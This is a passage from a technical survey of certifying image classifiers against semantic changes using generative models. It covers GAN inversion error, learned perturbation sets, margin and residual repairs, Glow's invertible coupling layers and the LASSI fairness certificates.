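If L2 is the usual mean squared error, its square root is a typical error per colour value. For HFGI, the method in GCert's footnote, this error is about 18 steps on the 256-level scale if pixel values run from −1 to 1, and about 37 if they run from 0 to 1. For MambaStyle, it is about 4 or 8 steps, respectively. Even the best of these methods therefore has a typical error larger than the single step the competition's pixel-ball benchmark allows.

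Achieving the lowest errors also has a drawback for certification. StyleGAN first turns its random code z into an intermediate code w, and both contain 512 numbers. *Geometry Preserving Loss Functions Promote Improved Adaptation of Blackbox Generative Model* (2026) notes that real images are difficult to embed in the space of either code, and uses a larger space, W+, because it reconstructs them better. In W+, each layer of the generator receives its own code. According to Lopez and colleagues, even W+ often loses fine details, so the most accurate methods also supply the output of one of the generator's internal layers.

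A photograph represented in this way no longer has a single code z, so a segment z + δv does not describe all of the generator's input. A verifier could start from the internal layer instead, but someone would first have to specify how its features should change as the face ages or turns. Lopez and colleagues describe these features as high-fidelity but hard to edit.

PTI instead finds a code for the photograph, then adjusts the generator's weights until that code reproduces the photograph more closely. A verifier could certify the adjusted generator, but each photograph would have a different generator, and the continuity training applied to the original would not automatically carry over.

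Optimizing the code harder may produce one unlike any used in training the generator, and moving such a code produces poor edits. So a code can reproduce the photograph fairly well at the start of the segment and still give implausible versions of it further along.

The average errors above also don't show which details are lost. In *Invertible generative models for inverse problems*, Asim, Daniels and colleagues (2019) used GANs trained on celebrity faces to recover photographs from incomplete measurements. A DCGAN removed one man's glasses and beard. A larger GAN, at 128 × 128 pixels, failed completely on features that are rare in the training set, such as darker skin tones and accessories. Additional measurements soon stopped improving either GAN's results, which Asim and colleagues attribute to images that the generators cannot represent. Losing such details matters more for a face-recognition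 certificate than an error of a few colour steps, because the reconstruction may lack the features by which people recognize the person.

### CycleGAN and the distance to the nearest image

CycleGAN avoids the search for a code because its input is an image. It translates pictures from one style to another, such as photographs to paintings, so the real photograph x enters the generator intact. But the classifier receives the translated picture, and the translation may change more than the style. The gap for CycleGAN is therefore between the intended change to x and the change the network makes. Training penalizes the difference between a photograph and the result of translating it there and back, which encourages the network to preserve the content but does not guarantee it. A network that reconstructs photographs well on average can still lose a distant pedestrian.

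We can measure the gap directly for GANs that start from a code. Katz, Corso and colleagues did so in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), two years before GCert. They verified a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using images from a camera on its wing. Their generator turns the aircraft's position and heading, plus two latent numbers, into an 8 × 16 greyscale image. They thought the generator was unlikely to reproduce any training image exactly, so for each real image they used a verification tool to find the closest image it could produce for the same position and heading, and recorded the distance between the two.

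Katz and colleagues could compare generators using the distribution of these distances. Their proof that the aircraft stays on the runway covers only generated images, but they also measured how far those images are from the ones the camera takes. Such an exhaustive search would be much harder for StyleGAN, which is far larger than their generator with four inputs and 128 pixels.

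## Learned perturbation sets: measuring the reconstruction error and allowing for it

Katz and colleagues measured how far their generator's images were from real ones but left those distances out of their proof. A certifier can also include them. If a generator can produce an image within a known distance of a photograph, a certificate that covers everything within that distance of the generated images also covers the photograph. This is the main alternative to an exact inverse. It requires a generator that comes close to real images and an error bound that holds for the particular photograph.

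### Learning from pairs of images

Wong and Kolter train their generator on pairs (x, x̃), where x̃ is an altered version of x, such as the same room under different light. The generator is a conditional VAE, so its decoder g receives the original image x as well as a latent code. A second network, the prior network, sees only x and outputs a centre μ(x) and a spread σ(x) for the codes. The perturbation set of x is then

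S(x) = {g(μ(x) + u·σ(x), x) : ‖u‖ ≤ ε}.

The decoder receives x directly, so the code only has to describe the change, and Wong and Kolter report none of the usual VAE blur. But S(x) is not guaranteed to contain x̃, or even x itself.

They therefore define two properties that a learned set should have. The "necessary subset" property requires S(x) to contain an image within a stated error of x̃. The "sufficient likelihood" property requires x̃ to have at least a stated probability density when the code is drawn at random from the ball. Certification depends on the first property, while the second is more useful for generating training data.

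Their first theorem derives the necessary subset property from the training loss. During training, an encoder sees both images of a pair and outputs a distribution over codes. Let e be the average squared error of the images decoded from those codes, and take a ball that contains a fraction 1 − α of the distribution. If every code in the ball had an error above e/(1 − α), the average over the whole distribution would exceed e. So at least one code in the ball has an error of at most e/(1 − α), which is about 1.11e for a ball that contains 90 percent of the distribution.

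That code must also lie in the region that the prior network defines without seeing x̃. The KL penalty in the loss limits how far the encoder's distribution can be from the prior's. If r is the radius of the ball and Kᵢ limits the penalty in latent dimension i, the code lies within

ε = Br + √(K₁ + … + Kₖ)

of the prior's centre, where B depends on the Kᵢ. A second theorem bounds the average error over random codes in the ball, but that bound is larger by an exponential factor.

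In both theorems, a low loss on a pair gives a bound for that pair. The loss may be higher on a new pair, so Wong and Kolter also measured the errors on held-out images. For each pair, they started from the encoder's code and searched the ball for a code whose image was closer to x̃. The error of the code they found is an upper limit on the distance from x̃ to the set, as in GAN inversion.

The average error was 0.11 for rotated, scaled and moved digits, 0.005 for 12 kinds of corruption of CIFAR-10 images (small colour photographs of objects and animals), and 0.006 for lighting changes in indoor scenes. If the CIFAR-10 figure is a mean squared error on pixel values from 0 to 1, pixel values were typically off by 18 levels on the 256-level scale.

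### Deterministic certificates over learned sets

Wong and Kolter certified classifiers over these sets by randomized smoothing, adding noise to the latent code. At the highest noise level, they certified 39.4 percent of CIFAR-10 test images at a latent radius of 3.9, the median distance of the corruptions' codes from the centre. They certified none at 10.2, the 75th percentile of those distances.

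Wu and colleagues replace smoothing with a deterministic verifier. The generator's last layer is difficult for the verifier because it applies the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ) to bring each pixel value between 0 and 1. The sigmoid is curved, so verifiers enclose it between straight lines. When a proof fails, the verifier returns a possible counterexample, but this may lie in a gap between the lines and the curve that no real input can reach.

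In that case, their method adds a bound made of two line segments that meet on the curve and exclude the false counterexample, then tries the proof again. A CIFAR-10 generator has 3,072 sigmoids, so the method keeps the problem small by adding bounds only where a proof has failed. For sheared (slanted) digits and the smallest pair of networks, the extra bounds raised the average certified radius from 0.139 to 0.157. This obstacle has shrunk since 2022. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN can now split problems into cases for general nonlinear functions.

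Wu and colleagues then took 100 correctly classified test images for each kind of change and counted how many they could certify within 20 minutes each. The table gives six of their ten tests.

| Change | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Digits, scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| Digits, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Digits, shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |
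| CIFAR-10, Gaussian blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |

On sheared digits at radius 0.1, 62.4 percent of 500 images could be certified for an ordinary classifier and 86.6 percent for one trained with a model of the shear. Accuracy on the generated images did not reliably indicate how many images could be certified. Two other classifiers had similar accuracy, 78.7 and 79.5 percent, but their certified shares were 37.0 and 73.8 percent.

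These radii are small. Each latent code contains eight numbers, and fewer than 1 in 2,000 codes drawn from the prior fall within radius 0.5, even under the ℓ∞ norm, which gives the largest ball. For CIFAR-10, Wong and Kolter chose a radius of 28, large enough to include the encoder's code for every altered image in a validation set. Cutting the radius to 5 would exclude fog, snow and frost. The two latent spaces differ, so the radii are not directly comparable, but a small ball may contain no good match for a real alteration. Wu and colleagues show sample images from their sets but don't report the sets' approximation errors.

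The digit sets also do not contain the digits they start from. The background pixels of an MNIST digit are exactly 0, but a sigmoid's output is always above 0. In exact arithmetic, no code can therefore make the generator return the original digit, even though the generator takes that digit as an input.

### Widening the certified set

The first repair adds a margin around every generated image. Suppose a verifier proves that

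f(D(z′) + η) = c for every z′ in Z and every η with ‖η‖ ≤ r.

If E(x) lies in Z and the reconstruction error ‖x − D(E(x))‖ is at most r, then the proof covers z′ = E(x) with η = x − D(E(x)). For this choice D(z′) + η = x, so f(x) = c. For a conditional generator, the nearest image found in S(x) can replace D(E(x)), and the same argument then covers x or x̃.

The verifier treats η as an additional input with one number per pixel. Under the ℓ∞ norm, each number ranges from −r to r, as in an ordinary pixel-ball task.

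In the two-pixel example, the photograph is x = (1, 0.4) and its reconstruction is (0.7, 0.7), so the largest error in either coordinate is 0.3. The generated images have second coordinates from 0.6 to 0.8. Adding a margin of 0.3 widens this range to [0.3, 1.1], which crosses the classifier's threshold of 0.5. Certification correctly fails, because the widened set contains x, which the classifier labels "negative", as well as images it labels "positive". It will fail for any Z that contains the code 0.7, because the photograph and its reconstruction have different labels.

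The repair works if the error is small compared with the distance to the threshold. The photograph (0.75, 0.65) has the same reconstruction, (0.7, 0.7), but an error of 0.05. The second coordinate then ranges over [0.55, 0.85], so the verifier certifies "positive" and the certificate covers the photograph.

In *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020) use a margin of this kind for rotations. Rotating a digital image requires interpolating between pixels, so rotating it by 10 degrees and then by 20 gives a slightly different image from rotating it by 30. They bound the ℓ2 size of this difference and build a classifier whose answer stays the same, with high probability, under any change up to that size.

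*GSmooth* (Hao, Ying and colleagues, 2022) allows for approximation error by shrinking the certificate instead of widening the perturbation set. They train a network to approximate a transformation such as zoom blur, then certify the classifier up to some strength R of the approximate transformation. If the network's output is within a small enough distance ε of the true result, the certificate for the real transformation extends beyond R(1 − Aε), where A does not depend on the classifier. With this correction, they certified 44.6 percent of CIFAR-10 images against zoom blur up to a strength of 0.5.

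For the learned sets above, the margin would be very large. A mean squared error of 0.005 over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image is an ℓ2 distance of √(3,072 × 0.005), or about 3.9. Randomized smoothing in pixel space with σ = 0.5 can certify that radius only if fewer than one noisy copy in 100 trillion gets a different label. The margin is therefore practical only if the generator is much more accurate.

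### Errors that can enter a proof

The margin must be at least as large as the reconstruction error on x, the photograph being certified. A single calculation gives this error for x itself, so a proof can use it.

An average reconstruction error over a test set cannot replace the error for an individual photograph. If 99 photographs have no error and one has an error of 1, the average is 0.01, and a margin of 0.01 is too small for the hundredth photograph. The average does limit how common large errors are, since at most a tenth of the photographs can have an error ten times the average or more, but it doesn't identify those photographs. The errors Wong and Kolter published are averages of this kind, although each image pair's own error could be used in a proof about that pair.

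An average over latent codes has the same weakness. Wong and Kolter give the example of an error that is zero except for a triangular spike of height a and width 2/a². As a grows, the average error tends to zero while the largest error grows without limit.

A verifier can bound the largest error over a region of codes. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020) does this for a VAE of handwritten digits. The method computes a lower and an upper limit for each pixel of the decoded image, measures the distance from the real pixel to the farther limit, and combines these distances. In the two-pixel example, both generated coordinates lie between 0.6 and 0.8, so neither is more than 0.4 from its value in x = (1, 0.4). This gives an ℓ2 bound of √(0.4² + 0.4²), or about 0.57. The true maximum is about 0.45, so the bound is loose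 but safe to use in a proof.

Another option is to bound the error for most images, rather than measure it for one photograph or take an average. Fischer and colleagues can choose E from training images and then estimate, with a stated confidence, how often a new image from the same distribution will stay within it. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) similarly computes high-confidence bounds on the perception errors of autonomous systems, and tightens them by letting them vary with the system's state. A guarantee based on such bounds includes the remaining failures in its stated probability.

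Measuring the reconstruction error on x is not enough to determine the error for a variation that nobody has photographed. If x shows a person today, the margin guarantees that the certified set includes x. But the set includes a real photograph of the same person ten years from now only if that photograph is also within r of some generated image.

### Adding the lost detail back

The second repair keeps the details that the generator lost and adds them to every image it produces. For one photograph x, define a new generator

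D′(z′) = D(z′) + (x − D(E(x))).

The term in brackets, called the residual, is a fixed image. At z′ = E(x), the two reconstructions cancel and D′ returns x exactly. The certificate covers x if E(x) lies in Z and a verifier proves that f(D′(z′)) = c for every z′ in Z. Adding a fixed image changes only the constants in a layer, so the proof needs no additional inputs, but each photograph needs its own version of the network.

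In the two-pixel example, the residual is (1, 0.4) − (0.7, 0.7) = (0.3, −0.3), and the new generator returns (t + 0.3, t − 0.3). As t runs from 0.6 to 0.8, the second coordinate runs from 0.3 to 0.5. It never exceeds the threshold, so the verifier certifies "negative" for the whole set, which now includes x. The invertible version of the generator produced the same set of images.

The margin repair failed on this photograph because it had to cover every shift of up to 0.3 in each coordinate. The residual repair covers only one of those shifts, but the shifted images may not look natural. For example, if the reconstruction has lost an earring, the residual restores it correctly in the original pose, but when the generated head turns, the earring stays at the same pixels and may end up beside the face. Pixel values can also leave their valid range. At t = 0.8, the first coordinate in the example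 is 1.1, which is out of range if the maximum is 1.

The formula comes from photo editing. Zhu, Krähenbühl and colleagues (2016), in *Generative Visual Manipulation on the Natural Image Manifold*, wanted to apply changes made to a GAN's image to the original photograph. They first tried adding the difference between the edited and unedited GAN images to the photograph, which gives the same result as adding the residual to the edited image. This introduced new artifacts because the photograph and the generated image were not perfectly aligned.

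Zhu and colleagues instead estimated how each part of the generated image moved and changed colour, and applied those changes to the photograph. A certificate for images made that way would also have to model the motion estimate, which is much harder than adding a constant. The fixed residual is better suited to changes that leave everything in place, such as slightly different lighting.

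## Glow: a generator whose every step can be undone

Widening the certified set and adding back a residual both compensate for a generator that cannot reproduce the photograph exactly. *Glow* (Kingma and Dhariwal, 2018) introduced a generator that needs neither. It is a normalizing flow, so its code for a 64 × 64 colour photograph has 12,288 values, as many as the photograph itself. The code can therefore hold everything a shorter one would discard, including the sensor noise.

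### Inverting a layer without inverting its network

Most neural networks cannot be run backwards. A ReLU turns both −1 and −2 into 0, so you can't tell from the output which of them was the input. Glow still uses ordinary networks with ReLUs but places them inside coupling layers.

A coupling layer splits its input into two parts, u and v. It leaves v unchanged, and a network m computes from v an amount to add to u:

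u′ = u + m(v), v′ = v.

To undo this, run the same network on v′, which is still v, and subtract the result:

v = v′, u = u′ − m(v′).

Undoing the layer requires computing m but never inverting it, so m can be any function. Suppose m squares its input and the layer receives u = 5 and v = −2. The layer outputs u′ = 5 + 4 = 9 and v′ = −2. Squaring has no inverse, because 2 and −2 have the same square, but we can still undo the layer by squaring −2 again and subtracting the result from 9, which gives u = 5.

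*NICE* (Dinh, Krueger and Bengio, 2014) introduced this additive coupling layer. *Density estimation using Real NVP* (Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio, 2016) extended it to an affine coupling layer, which also multiplies u by a factor computed from v. The paper also arranged the layers at several image scales.

### One step of Glow

Glow repeats a step made of three layers. In the table, h is a layer's input and h′ is its output when Glow maps an image to a code.

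| Layer | Image to code | Code to image |
|---|---|---|
| Activation normalization | h′ = s·h + b | h = (h′ − b)/s |
| Invertible 1 × 1 convolution | h′ = Wh | h = W⁻¹h′ |
| Affine coupling | u′ = s(v)·u + t(v), v′ = v | u = (u′ − t(v′))/s(v′), v = v′ |

Activation normalization gives each channel its own scale s and shift b. The channels of a colour image are its red, green and blue values, and deeper layers have more channels. Kingma and Dhariwal set s and b so that each channel starts with mean 0 and variance 1 on the first batch of images, then train both like any other weights. The layer has an inverse as long as no scale is zero.

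The 1 × 1 convolution multiplies the list of channel values at each pixel by a square matrix W, the same one everywhere in the image. A coupling layer leaves half of its input unchanged, so the convolution mixes the channels between coupling layers to let every number eventually affect every other. Earlier flows reversed the order of the channels instead. Kingma and Dhariwal found that a learned W fitted CIFAR-10 images better than reversal or a fixed random order, and took only about 7 percent more time. W starts as a random rotation, which always has an inverse.

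In the coupling layer, a small convolutional network computes t(v) and the logarithm of s(v). Taking the exponential makes s(v) positive, so the inverse never divides by zero. The network's last layer starts with its weights at zero, so the coupling layer changes nothing at first. Kingma and Dhariwal found that this helps train very deep flows.

To invert a whole stack, we undo the last layer first and work back to the beginning. If the encoder applies E₁, then E₂, and so on up to Eₖ, the decoder is

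D = E₁⁻¹ ∘ E₂⁻¹ ∘ … ∘ Eₖ⁻¹,

where the map on the right acts first.

### How a large image becomes a code

Passing every number through every layer would take a lot of computation, so Glow works in levels. Each level begins by folding every 2 × 2 block of pixels into one position with four times as many channels, so a 256 × 256 image with 3 channels becomes a 128 × 128 array with 12. After a series of steps, half of the channels become part of the code without further processing, and the other half go on to the next level.

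Kingma and Dhariwal's model of 256 × 256 faces has six levels of 32 steps each, 192 in total. The first five levels release 98,304, 49,152, 24,576, 12,288 and 6,144 numbers, and the last releases the remaining 6,144, for a total of 196,608, the number of colour values in the image. The decoder can reverse both the folding and the early exits, because folding only rearranges numbers and the early exits only set them aside.

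Kingma and Dhariwal trained this model on 5-bit images, which have 32 levels per colour instead of 256. They accepted slightly less accurate colours to get better-looking pictures. If a photograph is rounded to 5 bits before encoding, the decoder returns the rounded version, whose values can differ from the original by up to seven steps on the 256-level scale. The flow doesn't require this rounding. Asim and colleagues also trained Glow on 5-bit images, but used it to recover 8-bit originals.

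### Training by maximum likelihood

Even an untrained Glow with random weights reconstructs every photograph exactly, so its training loss doesn't need the reconstruction term that a VAE's has. But the untrained model's codes would be useless for certification, because no direction in its latent space would correspond to age or pose until the model was trained.

Kingma and Dhariwal start from a standard normal density over codes, written p(z). The density that the flow assigns to an image x follows from the change-of-variables formula:

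log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det J(x)|, with z = E(x).

J(x) is the encoder's Jacobian, and its determinant is the factor by which the encoder expands volume near x. For example, a one-dimensional encoder that doubles every distance maps an interval of images of length 0.1 to an interval of codes of length 0.2. Both intervals have the same probability, so the density at x is twice the density at its code.

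For a 64 × 64 colour image, J has about 151 million entries, and computing the determinant of an arbitrary matrix that large would be impractical. The determinant is easy to compute for a coupling layer because its Jacobian is triangular when v is listed before u, so the determinant is the product of the diagonal entries. Those entries are 1 for each number in v and the corresponding scale for each number in u. The derivatives of the network inside the layer lie off the diagonal, so they don't affect the determinant.

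The layer therefore adds the sum of log s(v) to the log-density, or nothing if the coupling is additive. Activation normalization adds the sum of log |s| over its channels, times the number of pixels. The convolution adds log |det W| at each pixel. This term also helps keep W invertible, because it tends to minus infinity as the determinant of W approaches zero.

Maximum-likelihood training adjusts the weights to raise the average log p(x) over the training images. The log p(z) term is larger for codes closer to the origin, where the normal density is highest, so on its own it would reward an encoder for squeezing all images into a tiny region there. The determinant term penalizes this because squeezing reduces volume. Together, the two terms push the encoder to spread the training images out roughly like samples from a normal distribution.

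### Why the certified set includes the photograph's neighbours

Exact inversion puts the photograph x in the certified set, since D(E(x)) = x. The residual repair did this too, but a flow also covers images close to x, provided the certified region of codes extends in every latent direction.

Let Z be an open region of codes that contains E(x). Open means that Z contains a small ball around each of its codes. The encoder is continuous, so E(x′) lies in Z for every image x′ close enough to x. Decoding gives D(E(x′)) = x′, so x′ belongs to D(Z). The certified set D(Z) therefore contains every image within some positive distance of x. The same argument works around any other image in D(Z), so D(Z) is also open.

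The argument uses the inverse identity at both x and x′. A VAE's encoder is also continuous and maps x′ to a code in Z, but its decoder then returns a different image. The residual repair shifts the VAE's thin surface of images so that it passes through x, but nearly all neighbours of x still lie off it.

*Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (Papamakarios, Nalisnick et al., 2019) defines flows as differentiable in both directions. A ReLU inside a coupling layer makes the flow non-differentiable at some points, but continuity is enough for the argument.

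To find out how much of the neighbourhood the certificate covers, suppose that the encoder has a Lipschitz constant L, so that

‖E(x′) − E(x)‖ ≤ L‖x′ − x‖.

Let Z be the latent ball of radius r around E(x). If an image x′ is within r/L of the photograph x, its code lies in Z. The certified set therefore contains the whole pixel ball of radius r/L around x, along with any images farther from x that the generator produces from Z.

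The constant L may hold only near x. *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* (Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues, 2020) proves that additive coupling layers have a single Lipschitz constant for all inputs, while affine layers have only local ones. In the affine layer u′ = u·eᵛ, for example, a small change in v changes u′ in proportion to u, which has no upper bound. If L holds for images within distance R of x, the guaranteed pixel radius is the smaller of R and r/L.

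A proven value of L may also be too large to be useful. We can bound L for a stack of layers by multiplying their constants. If each of the 192 steps in the face model stretched distances by a factor of at most 1.1, the product would be about 90 million, and the guaranteed radius would be negligible. The true constant near x could be much smaller, because the layers may not all stretch in the same direction. Without a good bound on that constant, we know that the certificate covers a pixel ball, but not whether the ball is large enough to be useful.

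### A coupling layer on two pixels

The two-pixel photograph x = (1, 0.4) shows the whole argument in numbers. Take a generator with one additive coupling layer:

x₁ = z₁, x₂ = z₂ + max(z₁, 0).

The function max(z₁, 0) is a ReLU and has no inverse, but the layer does:

z₁ = x₁, z₂ = x₂ − max(x₁, 0).

The code of x is (1, 0.4 − 1) = (1, −0.6), which decodes to (1, −0.6 + 1) = (1, 0.4).

Let Z contain every code within 0.04 of this one in each coordinate, so that z₁ runs from 0.96 to 1.04 and z₂ from −0.64 to −0.56. Since z₁ is positive throughout, x₂ = z₁ + z₂, which ranges from

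0.96 − 0.64 = 0.32 to 1.04 − 0.56 = 0.48.

The classifier outputs "positive" only if the second pixel exceeds 0.5, so a verifier can certify "negative" for all of Z. This matches the classifier's output for x, unlike the "positive" certified with the diagonal-line generator.

The certificate also covers every image within 0.02 of x in each pixel. Changing each pixel by at most 0.02 moves z₁ by at most 0.02. It moves z₂ = x₂ − x₁ by at most 0.04, because the two changes can add up, so the code stays in Z. In the ℓ∞ norm, the encoder's Lipschitz constant near x is 2, and the guaranteed radius is r/L = 0.04/2 = 0.02.

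The certified set is larger than this square and is a parallelogram with corners at (0.96, 0.32), (0.96, 0.40), (1.04, 0.48) and (1.04, 0.40). It extends furthest where both pixels rise or fall together. The set includes the image (1.04, 0.48), although its second pixel differs from that of x by 0.08. The image (1.03, 0.37) is closer to x but lies outside the set because its pixels change in opposite directions.

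This layer only adds numbers and applies a ReLU, so it is piecewise affine, and exact verifiers can process it. An affine coupling layer multiplies two quantities that both vary with the input, which is much harder for these verifiers to process.

### A segment covers the photograph but not its noise

Many certificates concern a few directions in latent space instead of a full ball. Kingma and Dhariwal found such directions in Glow by averaging the codes of faces with an attribute, such as a smile, and subtracting the average code of faces without it. Adding a multiple of this difference to a photograph's code changes the attribute, and a multiple of zero returns the original photograph. They also decoded points between the codes of pairs of real photographs and judged that almost all of the resulting images looked like realistic faces.

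A segment of codes through E(x) decodes to a curve of images through x. The certificate covers the photograph exactly, which ApproxLine and GCert could not guarantee, but a curve has no volume, so it misses nearly all of the photograph's neighbours. In the two-pixel example, fixing z₂ at −0.6 and varying only z₁ gives the images (z₁, z₁ − 0.6) for z₁ near 1, which include (1, 0.4) but not (1, 0.41).

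The same holds for several directions, as long as there are fewer of them than the image has dimensions. As with a GAN's narrow code, the resulting images form a set of zero volume. If a camera takes a second picture of the same motionless face, the new sensor noise will almost certainly put it outside that set.

To cover the noise as well, we can surround the segment with a small latent ball:

Z = {E(x) + t·a + η : |t| ≤ ε, ‖η‖ ≤ r}.

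The certified set then contains a pixel ball around every image on the curve, not only the photograph. But for a 64 × 64 image, the verifier now has to handle 12,288 varying inputs instead of one.

The latent ball extends much further in some pixel directions than in others. Asim and colleagues found that, for changes of the same size in pixel space, random changes moved Glow's code further than natural changes between photographs. A latent ball therefore contains smaller random changes than natural ones, and the noise directions may largely determine L. The ball's image in pixel space resembles the stretched ellipsoids of Niazi and colleagues, but here the generator determines the shape, which can be curved.

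### Recovering familiar and unfamiliar photographs

Exact inversion also means that Glow's range contains every image, including television static. Asim and colleagues tested whether such a generator is still useful by comparing Glow with GANs at recovering photographs. They took random weighted sums of a photograph's pixel values, then searched for a code whose image gave the same sums. For 64 × 64 images, they compared Glow with a DCGAN whose codes have 100 numbers. For 128 × 128 images, they compared Glow, whose codes have 49,152 numbers, with a GAN whose codes have 512.

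On celebrity faces that none of the models had seen in training, Glow recovered images more accurately than either GAN over a wide range of measurements. The GANs soon stopped improving with extra measurements. Glow does not have this limit, and with a complete set of exact measurements it could in principle recover any image perfectly.

Asim and colleagues then used faces from the Flickr Faces High Quality collection, with skin tones, ages, beards and glasses that were rare in the training photographs. Glow's accuracy fell only gradually, and it kept features that the GANs lost. However, an untrained network fitted separately to each photograph did about as well on these faces. Glow's advantage over the GANs may therefore come less from what it learned about faces than from its ability to represent images unlike its training photographs.

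Asim and colleagues trained Glow only on faces, then tested it on photographs of a car, a house door and butterfly wings. It recovered the photographs well from random sums of their pixels, but the results were worse when it had to fill in hidden parts of them. Filling a gap requires information about what usually belongs there, which an exact inverse does not provide. For certification, this means a Glow trained on faces can encode a photograph of a car without loss, but the variations it generates may not be plausible cars.

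The denoising tests give more direct evidence that Glow can represent sensor noise. Asim and colleagues searched for a code that reproduced a noisy photograph, with a penalty on codes far from the origin. If the penalty was too weak, Glow reproduced the noise along with the face. With a suitable penalty, Glow left out the noise and beat BM3D, a standard denoising method, by almost 2 decibels, or about a third less squared error. The same penalty did not help the DCGAN, whose main problem was the faces it could not represent. For its certificates to cover the photograph the camera took, a generator must be able to reproduce noise, even though a denoiser should not.

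These comparisons do not isolate the effect of invertibility, because the models also differed in size and training. The Glow model for 128 × 128 images had about 129 million parameters, and the GAN had 13.6 million. Recovering one photograph with Glow took around 11 minutes on a graphics card. Encoding a complete photograph is much quicker because it takes a single pass through the network.

Coupling layers also work on larger and more varied photographs. Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, trained an invertible network on 224 × 224 images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects and animals. They had to replace operations that discard information, such as keeping only the largest value in each block of pixels. They modelled the network's design on ResNet-50, a common classifier, but it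 needed about twice as many parameters and calculations.

Rounding on a computer can still spoil an inverse that is exact on paper, especially for images unlike those in the training set.

### Training classifiers on perturbed Glow codes

Yüksel, Stich and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic Perturbations with Normalizing Flows for Improved Generalization*, applied the neighbourhood property to real images to train more accurate classifiers. They encoded each training image with Glow, changed its code slightly, decoded the result and trained the classifier on it under the original label. Some changes were random, and others came from a three-step search for a nearby code whose decoded image the classifier did badly on.

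They compared this with a VAE-GAN, a hybrid generator whose decoder only approximately inverts its encoder. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that each classifier got right.

| Training method | 5% of the training images | All training images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crops and flips | 64.1 | 95.2 |
| VAE-GAN codes | 58.9 | 94.2 |
| Glow codes, random changes | 70.1 | 96.3 |
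| Glow codes, searched changes | 80.4 | 96.6 |

The VAE-GAN was at a disadvantage because it was trained without the crops and flips. When Yüksel and colleagues removed these from every method and used 5 percent of the images, plain training reached 49.8 percent, the VAE-GAN 49.4, and the two Glow methods 54.9 and 58.2. They suggest that the VAE-GAN does worse than Glow because its decoding is inexact. But its codes also had only 25 numbers, and Glow may model the images better. Yüksel and colleagues leave separating these explanations to future work.

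Glow also helped with images unlike those it was trained on. A classifier trained normally on 5 percent of the training images in a collection of photographed house numbers reached 81.2 percent accuracy. Training with searched changes raised this to 86.9 percent when Glow had been trained on house numbers, and to 90.5 percent when it had been trained on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles.

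A latent ball also spreads out unevenly in pixel space. The searched changes moved a code by at most 1 in the ℓ2 norm but the image by 4.6 on average. The random changes moved each latent number by up to 0.25, a total distance of roughly 10, but the image by only 4.2. A standard pixel attack moved the image by 1.1. Although both kinds of latent change moved the image further than the pixel attack did, they gave images that were statistically much closer to the CIFAR-10 training set.

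When Yüksel and colleagues ran the search against test images, the accuracy of an ordinarily trained classifier fell from 95.2 to 58.8 percent. Training on changes found by the search helped, but accuracy still fell from 96.6 to 76.4 percent. Neither classifier is certified even on the images it still labeled correctly, because three steps of search cover only a few of the codes in the ball.

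## LASSI: certificates for real photographs through Glow

LASSI is a method for training classifiers on Glow codes and certifying their answers. Peychev and colleagues published it in 2021 and presented it in 2022 at ECCV, a computer-vision conference. Yüksel and colleagues tried only a few codes near each photograph's code, whereas LASSI covers every code on a line segment.

The aim is individual fairness, which requires a model to treat similar people alike. For example, a smile detector's prediction should not change if the person's skin is made paler. The proof has the same form as one for a change of pose or age.

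### Choosing the segment

LASSI encodes the photograph x with Glow, takes a vector a that changes a sensitive attribute such as skin tone, and forms the segment

S(x) = {E(x) + t·a : |t| ≤ ε}.

The images D(S(x)) decoded from this segment are the similar individuals whom the model must treat like x. Because Glow is invertible, the image at t = 0 is x itself. For skin tone, positive values of t make the skin paler and negative values make it darker. If several attributes vary at once, each has its own vector and t, and ε limits the combined size of the steps.

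In the main experiments, a is the difference between the average codes of faces with and without an attribute, which Kingma and Dhariwal used to edit faces. With ε = 1, the segment extends by the full length of a in each direction. For 64 × 64 celebrity faces, a has length 7.8 for "young", 11.5 for "pale skin" and 15.8 for "blond hair". Only 4.3 percent of the training faces are labeled "pale skin", so the average for pale faces is based on far fewer images than the average for the rest.

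Peychev and colleagues also tried three other ways to choose a. One trains a linear classifier to detect the attribute from the code, then uses the direction perpendicular to its decision boundary. Another adapts a published method for removing bias from attribute classifiers. The last starts from a trained smile classifier and searches for directions in which it is biased. These directions need not correspond to any named attribute.

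A certificate depends on the exact vector, because the vector defines the certified set. ETH Zurich's SRI Lab, which released LASSI's code, warns that recomputing the vectors with different hardware or software may not reproduce them exactly, so it offers the original vectors for download.

### Bounding the representation with center smoothing

In LASSI's model, a network R turns the encoder's code into another list of numbers, called a representation, and a classifier C labels it. This separation lets one organization train the representation and others attach classifiers for their own tasks. For the proof, LASSI first bounds how far the representation can move as the code moves along the segment, then checks that the label stays the same within that distance.

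The bound on the representation comes from center smoothing, which Kumar and Goldstein (2021) developed for models whose outputs are not labels, such as the box a face detector draws around a face. Randomized smoothing returns the most common label under noise, but noisy representations are rarely identical, so there is usually no most common one. Center smoothing instead finds the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs and returns its centre.

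An average would be simpler, but outliers can move it a long way. If 19 of 20 outputs are close to 3 and the other is 1,000, the average is about 53. The smallest interval containing half of the outputs stays close to 3 however large the outlier becomes.

LASSI adds noise only along the attribute vector. The smoothed representation R̂(z) is the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs

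R(z + τ·a),

where τ is a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ = 0.65. All the noisy codes therefore lie on one line.

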